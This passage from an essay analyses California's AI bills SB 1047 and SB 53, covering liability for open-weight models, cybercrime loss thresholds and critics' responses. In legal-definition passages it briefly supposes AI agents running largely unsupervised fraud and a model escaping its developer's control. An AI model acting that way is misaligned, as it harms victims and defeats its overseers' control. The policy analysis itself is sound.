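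The drafters meant Meta to remain responsible, however, if someone spent only a few thousand dollars retraining a covered Llama model to give advice on chemical weapons. The Attorney General would have had to show that Meta had failed to take reasonable care and that its model had "materially enabled" the harm. Calvin wrote that a developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch. Information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count either, so reciting public manuals would not have been enough, though providing an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers would have been.

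The malware emails would probably have fallen outside the bill. The final text excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to do the harm. Who wrote the email doesn't affect the malware's ability to lock a hospital's files. A prosecutor could argue that the email contributed materially by persuading someone to open the attachment, but that argument would have been hard to win against the developer of a general-purpose model, especially since any rival model or competent human fraudster could have written the same email.

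The amendments therefore addressed most of Pope's objections about retraining and malware, but left some reason to withhold weights. If tests had shown that a model could give serious help with a weapon after a few hours of fine-tuning, releasing it would have been legally dangerous, as the bill's backers intended. A company whose tests were inconclusive would have had a harder choice. Civil penalties now applied only after harm or an imminent threat. The maximum for a first violation was $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing power, but damages could have been far larger.

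### Critics after August

In a statement reported by TechCrunch (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*), Wiener said the August amendments built on earlier changes made "to accommodate the unique needs of the open source community". Some critics agreed that he had done much to accommodate that community, and Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *AI #78*, an issue of his newsletter. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had worried most that the shutdown rule might in effect ban open source and that a fixed computing threshold would eventually cover everything. He now considered both problems resolved. Samuel Hammond, who had thought the bill went too far, called it "very reasonable", and Foster, who had raised the case of the combined models, decided that it was "not a bad bill".

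Lee welcomed the changes but was not convinced that California needed such a law. Dean Ball acknowledged improvements but stayed opposed. So did Lofgren, who objected that the bill still applied "liability to downstream use". This was true of cheap modifications. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, quoted her objection with approval and argued that California should punish people who misuse AI and leave researchers alone.

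A coalition letter from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, may be the most careful statement of the fear, which Pope shared, that the bill would discourage open-weight releases. Its signatories accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open AI near the frontier. Neither Pope nor Belrose appears to have commented publicly on the amended text, so it is unclear whether the changes would have satisfied either of them.

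### Open releases since the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill, so later open-weight releases cannot show whether it would have held any back. The bill's duties would have depended on each model's training cost and its test results after fine-tuning. Some developers might have run the tests and published anyway, while others might have delayed a release for a few months or withheld it indefinitely. Wiener told Piper that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they trained their models. But a foreign laboratory with little business there might have ignored it, and Californians could still have downloaded its weights.

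## Could ordinary cybercrime have triggered the $500 million threshold?

Pope argued that ordinary criminals could use an open model just as its developer released it, without retraining it or adding malware, and that the damage they did could add up until the model counted as hazardous.

Pope calculated his figure of $625 million by taking 5% of the roughly $12.5 billion in losses that the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report* gives for the year. He assumed that 5% of cybercriminals would use the most capable open model and that they would do an average amount of damage. He concluded that the bill would ban any open model better than those already available, even if the model didn't increase the damage.

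The bill applied only to covered models, and it barred developers from releasing one while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. That could have amounted to a ban for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. The bill did not impose an automatic ban at the $500 million threshold.

The loss figure is correct and probably too low. It is the total of "potential losses" in 880,418 complaints, and the FBI calls it conservative because many victims never report. When FBI agents infiltrated the systems of the ransomware gang Hive, they found only about 20% of its victims had gone to the police.

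The 5% is Pope's assumption. Later figures suggest it was high but not absurd. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) attributes $893 million, or about 4.3%, of that year's $20.9 billion in losses to complaints involving AI. That total covers every AI system, so the share of any one open model must have been smaller, although victims cannot always tell whether a scammer used AI.

A bigger difficulty is that Pope's $12.5 billion total consists mostly of fraud, and the bill's dollar thresholds did not apply to fraud in general. Investment fraud accounted for $4.57 billion. Another $2.9 billion came from business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a company's email account to redirect payments. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, accounted for only $59.6 million, though that figure excludes lost business and the cost of repairs.

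### What the damage clauses covered

The April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set a $500 million threshold in two provisions. One covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "via a single incident or multiple related incidents". The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California.

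A case in the FBI's 2023 report shows how much this left out. In March 2023, fraudsters used a compromised email account to take $50 million from an infrastructure construction project in New York. Banks froze almost $46 million of it. Although the victim worked on critical infrastructure, the criminals diverted money without disabling anything, so the theft would be hard to call an attack on infrastructure. Even if it were one, reaching the threshold would take ten related thefts of that size.

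Pope's method gives a much smaller number if it starts from the crimes closest to those the clause describes. The FBI's 2025 report groups ransomware, other malware, data breaches, hijacked phone numbers and networks of hijacked computers as "cyber threats". Reported losses from these were about $666 million in 2023, and 5% of that is $33 million. For that 5% share to reach $500 million, true losses would have to be 15 times the reported ones, and every victim would have to be critical infrastructure. The attacks would also have to be related. The bill did not define "related", and a lawyer might argue that attacks by strangers qualify because they all used the same model, but that would be a strained reading.

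The other provision covered crimes that a model commits on its own, also with a $500 million threshold. A fraudster who has a model draft emails is committing the crime himself, so most of the fraud in Pope's total fell outside this clause too. The clause would more arguably have covered an AI agent that chose the victims, talked to them and collected the money. It did not mention infrastructure or require the incidents to be related, so losses from thousands of small scams might have counted together. Fraud by autonomous agents could therefore have met the bill's threshold most easily, but Pope's calculation did not depend on such agents.

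That left the catch-all for other threats "of comparable severity". Pope's argument worked only if this clause covered any $500 million of harm. Mowshowitz replied that it could not, because the provisions on infrastructure and autonomous crime would then be pointless. He thought a harm would have to be similarly acute, such as a very large riot, or much more costly. Scattered harms such as medical errors or malware emails would have to add up to at least billions of dollars, counting only damage that would not have happened otherwise. On that reading, Pope's $625 million was too small, and by Pope's own assumption none of it was additional harm.

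Mowshowitz's reading is better, since legislators who wanted to cover any $500 million loss could have written that. But the bill did not define "comparable severity", so a developer would have had to trust a court to agree with his reading. A commenter on one of Mowshowitz's later posts feared that a governor could stretch the catch-all to cover political misinformation. Mowshowitz was confident that the courts would follow the text and offered to bet on it.

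He still wanted clearer wording to protect generally useful abilities. For example, if a model handled a company's payroll taxes well and the savings let the company hire someone who built a nuclear weapon, he thought the harm should not be attributed to the model. He also wanted the $500 million threshold to rise with inflation, and the final text included this.

### The comparison rule

The spring version of the bill counted a harm only if it would have been significantly harder to cause without any covered model. This rule is directly relevant to Pope's claim that the bill could ban a model that added nothing to the damage.

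Suppose there are two covered models, Alder and Birch. A gang would need a year and several experts to break into a regional power grid without either model, but only a month with either one. Alder is already public, and Birch's developer wants to publish too. Releasing Birch would not make the attack any easier for the gang. But Birch still has a hazardous capability under the bill, because the attack would be much harder without any covered model.

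Mowshowitz defended this feature with a similar pair of models, arguing that if each developer could say the criminals would otherwise have used the other's model, neither would ever be responsible. Under his proposed comparison with models known to be safe, Birch would get the same classification as Alder, whether safe or hazardous.

That would have protected models that merely make everyone more productive. It would not have helped Birch if Alder was dangerous, so part of Pope's objection still holds: the bill could have blocked a release that added no harm. If Alder runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it, and publishing Birch would then make a large difference. If Alder's weights are public, nobody can withdraw them, and keeping Birch private achieves much less. But under a rule that excused Birch for this reason, one reckless release would also excuse every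 later model of the same strength.

The limited duty exemption covered models no more capable than ones already exempt. Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that it had done "an excellent job" of preventing false alarms, but it did not cover Pope's case, which concerned open models better than any already available.

In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing both the exemption and the comparison rule. It objected that the rule excused too much, the opposite of Pope's complaint. The committee wrote that the bill might not have covered a robot's stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. It replaced the rule with an exclusion for harm caused by publicly accessible information. It admitted that this was imperfect, partly because information found online might have come from another advanced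 AI.

### Fixed totals and a cost-benefit test

If Pope was right that any widely used model will eventually have $500 million of side effects, the dollar figure measures how much people use a model as well as how dangerous it is. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the threshold for massive harm "somewhat too low", though not a terrible choice. Raising the threshold would only postpone Pope's problem, because a popular model would pass the higher total later.

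John Pressman, another participant in the debate that spring, argued that criminals share in the benefits of any general technology, so an absolute limit on harm mostly limits how much impact the technology can have. He wanted the law to weigh the extra benefit of releasing a model's weights against the extra harm instead. His example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which he understood to judge products by whether they do more good than harm overall.

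Mowshowitz agreed that a rule against major harm tends to become a rule against major activity, but he disliked the FTC as an example to follow. He thought the agency lets companies do what they want and then punishes those it decides against, which leaves a lot of room for favouritism. This would work especially badly for open weights, since a developer cannot take back a release that fails the test. A company with a closed model could withdraw it, but might not survive doing so every time the agency asked questions, and the courts would be too slow to settle the matter.

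He was willing to consider a cost-benefit test before release. A developer could show that its model had no hazardous capabilities, and the law would then presume that the benefits outweighed the costs. Otherwise, the developer could document the dangers and argue that the benefits were greater. Similar models would have to be judged partly as a group, or each developer could again say that the harm would have happened anyway.

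This is a better answer to Pope than raising the threshold, but it would be hard to apply. A developer can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack but would struggle to predict the benefits of an open model, which depend on what thousands of strangers will do with it. If an official had to approve the result of an advance test, the bill would also have been more like a licensing scheme, and Mowshowitz did not settle who would decide.

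### The same criminals under the final text

The California Legislature's final version narrowed the infrastructure provision by requiring that the model itself conduct the cyberattack or provide "precise instructions" for it. Helping a fraudster write a persuasive investment pitch would not have qualified, however much money it brought in.

Pope's argument could still have applied to the clause on autonomous crime. The clause now covered a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and loss of property counted as harm. The crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which would include most fraud. The harm still did not have to come from a single incident. If criminals had used copies of one open model to run $625 million of largely unsupervised scams, the Attorney General could have argued that the total passed the threshold.

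The developer would have had a good defence, because the bill required that its release had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Mowshowitz took "materially" to mean that the release had to contribute significantly and make a real difference to the outcome. If scammers would have stolen just as much without the model, as Pope assumed, the case should have failed.

The outcome is less clear if they could have stolen as much only by using a rival model. Calvin's example of an attacker able to build a dangerous model from scratch does not cover one who could have switched to a competitor's model. The exclusion for public information would not have helped Birch's developer, because it applied only to information available from sources "other than a covered model", which ruled out Alder's answers.

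A comment under *My takes on SB 1047*, another LessWrong post, stressed that the "ordinary person" test limited the exclusion. That limit would have mattered for hacking too. The exclusion would have covered a generic scam email, since anyone can find examples, but it might not have covered working attack code assembled from technical security bulletins.

### SB 53

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

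- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft carried out without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of its developer or user.

Pope's $625 million is below the new threshold. His 5% would come to just over $1 billion at 2025 levels of cybercrime, but that would still be the total of many separate crimes. The definition of theft includes "theft by false pretense", so fraud by an autonomous agent can count, but only if one incident causes the whole loss. That incident would have to be more than 20 times as large as the New York construction fraud.

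California's SB 53 (2025) keeps a version of the problem with Alder and Birch. Information does not count if it is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer therefore still cannot rely on a rival model giving the same answer.

This matters much less than it did under SB 1047, because SB 53 does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. A large company could therefore find that its model posed a catastrophic risk, disclose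 this and publish the weights anyway, if its plan allowed it.
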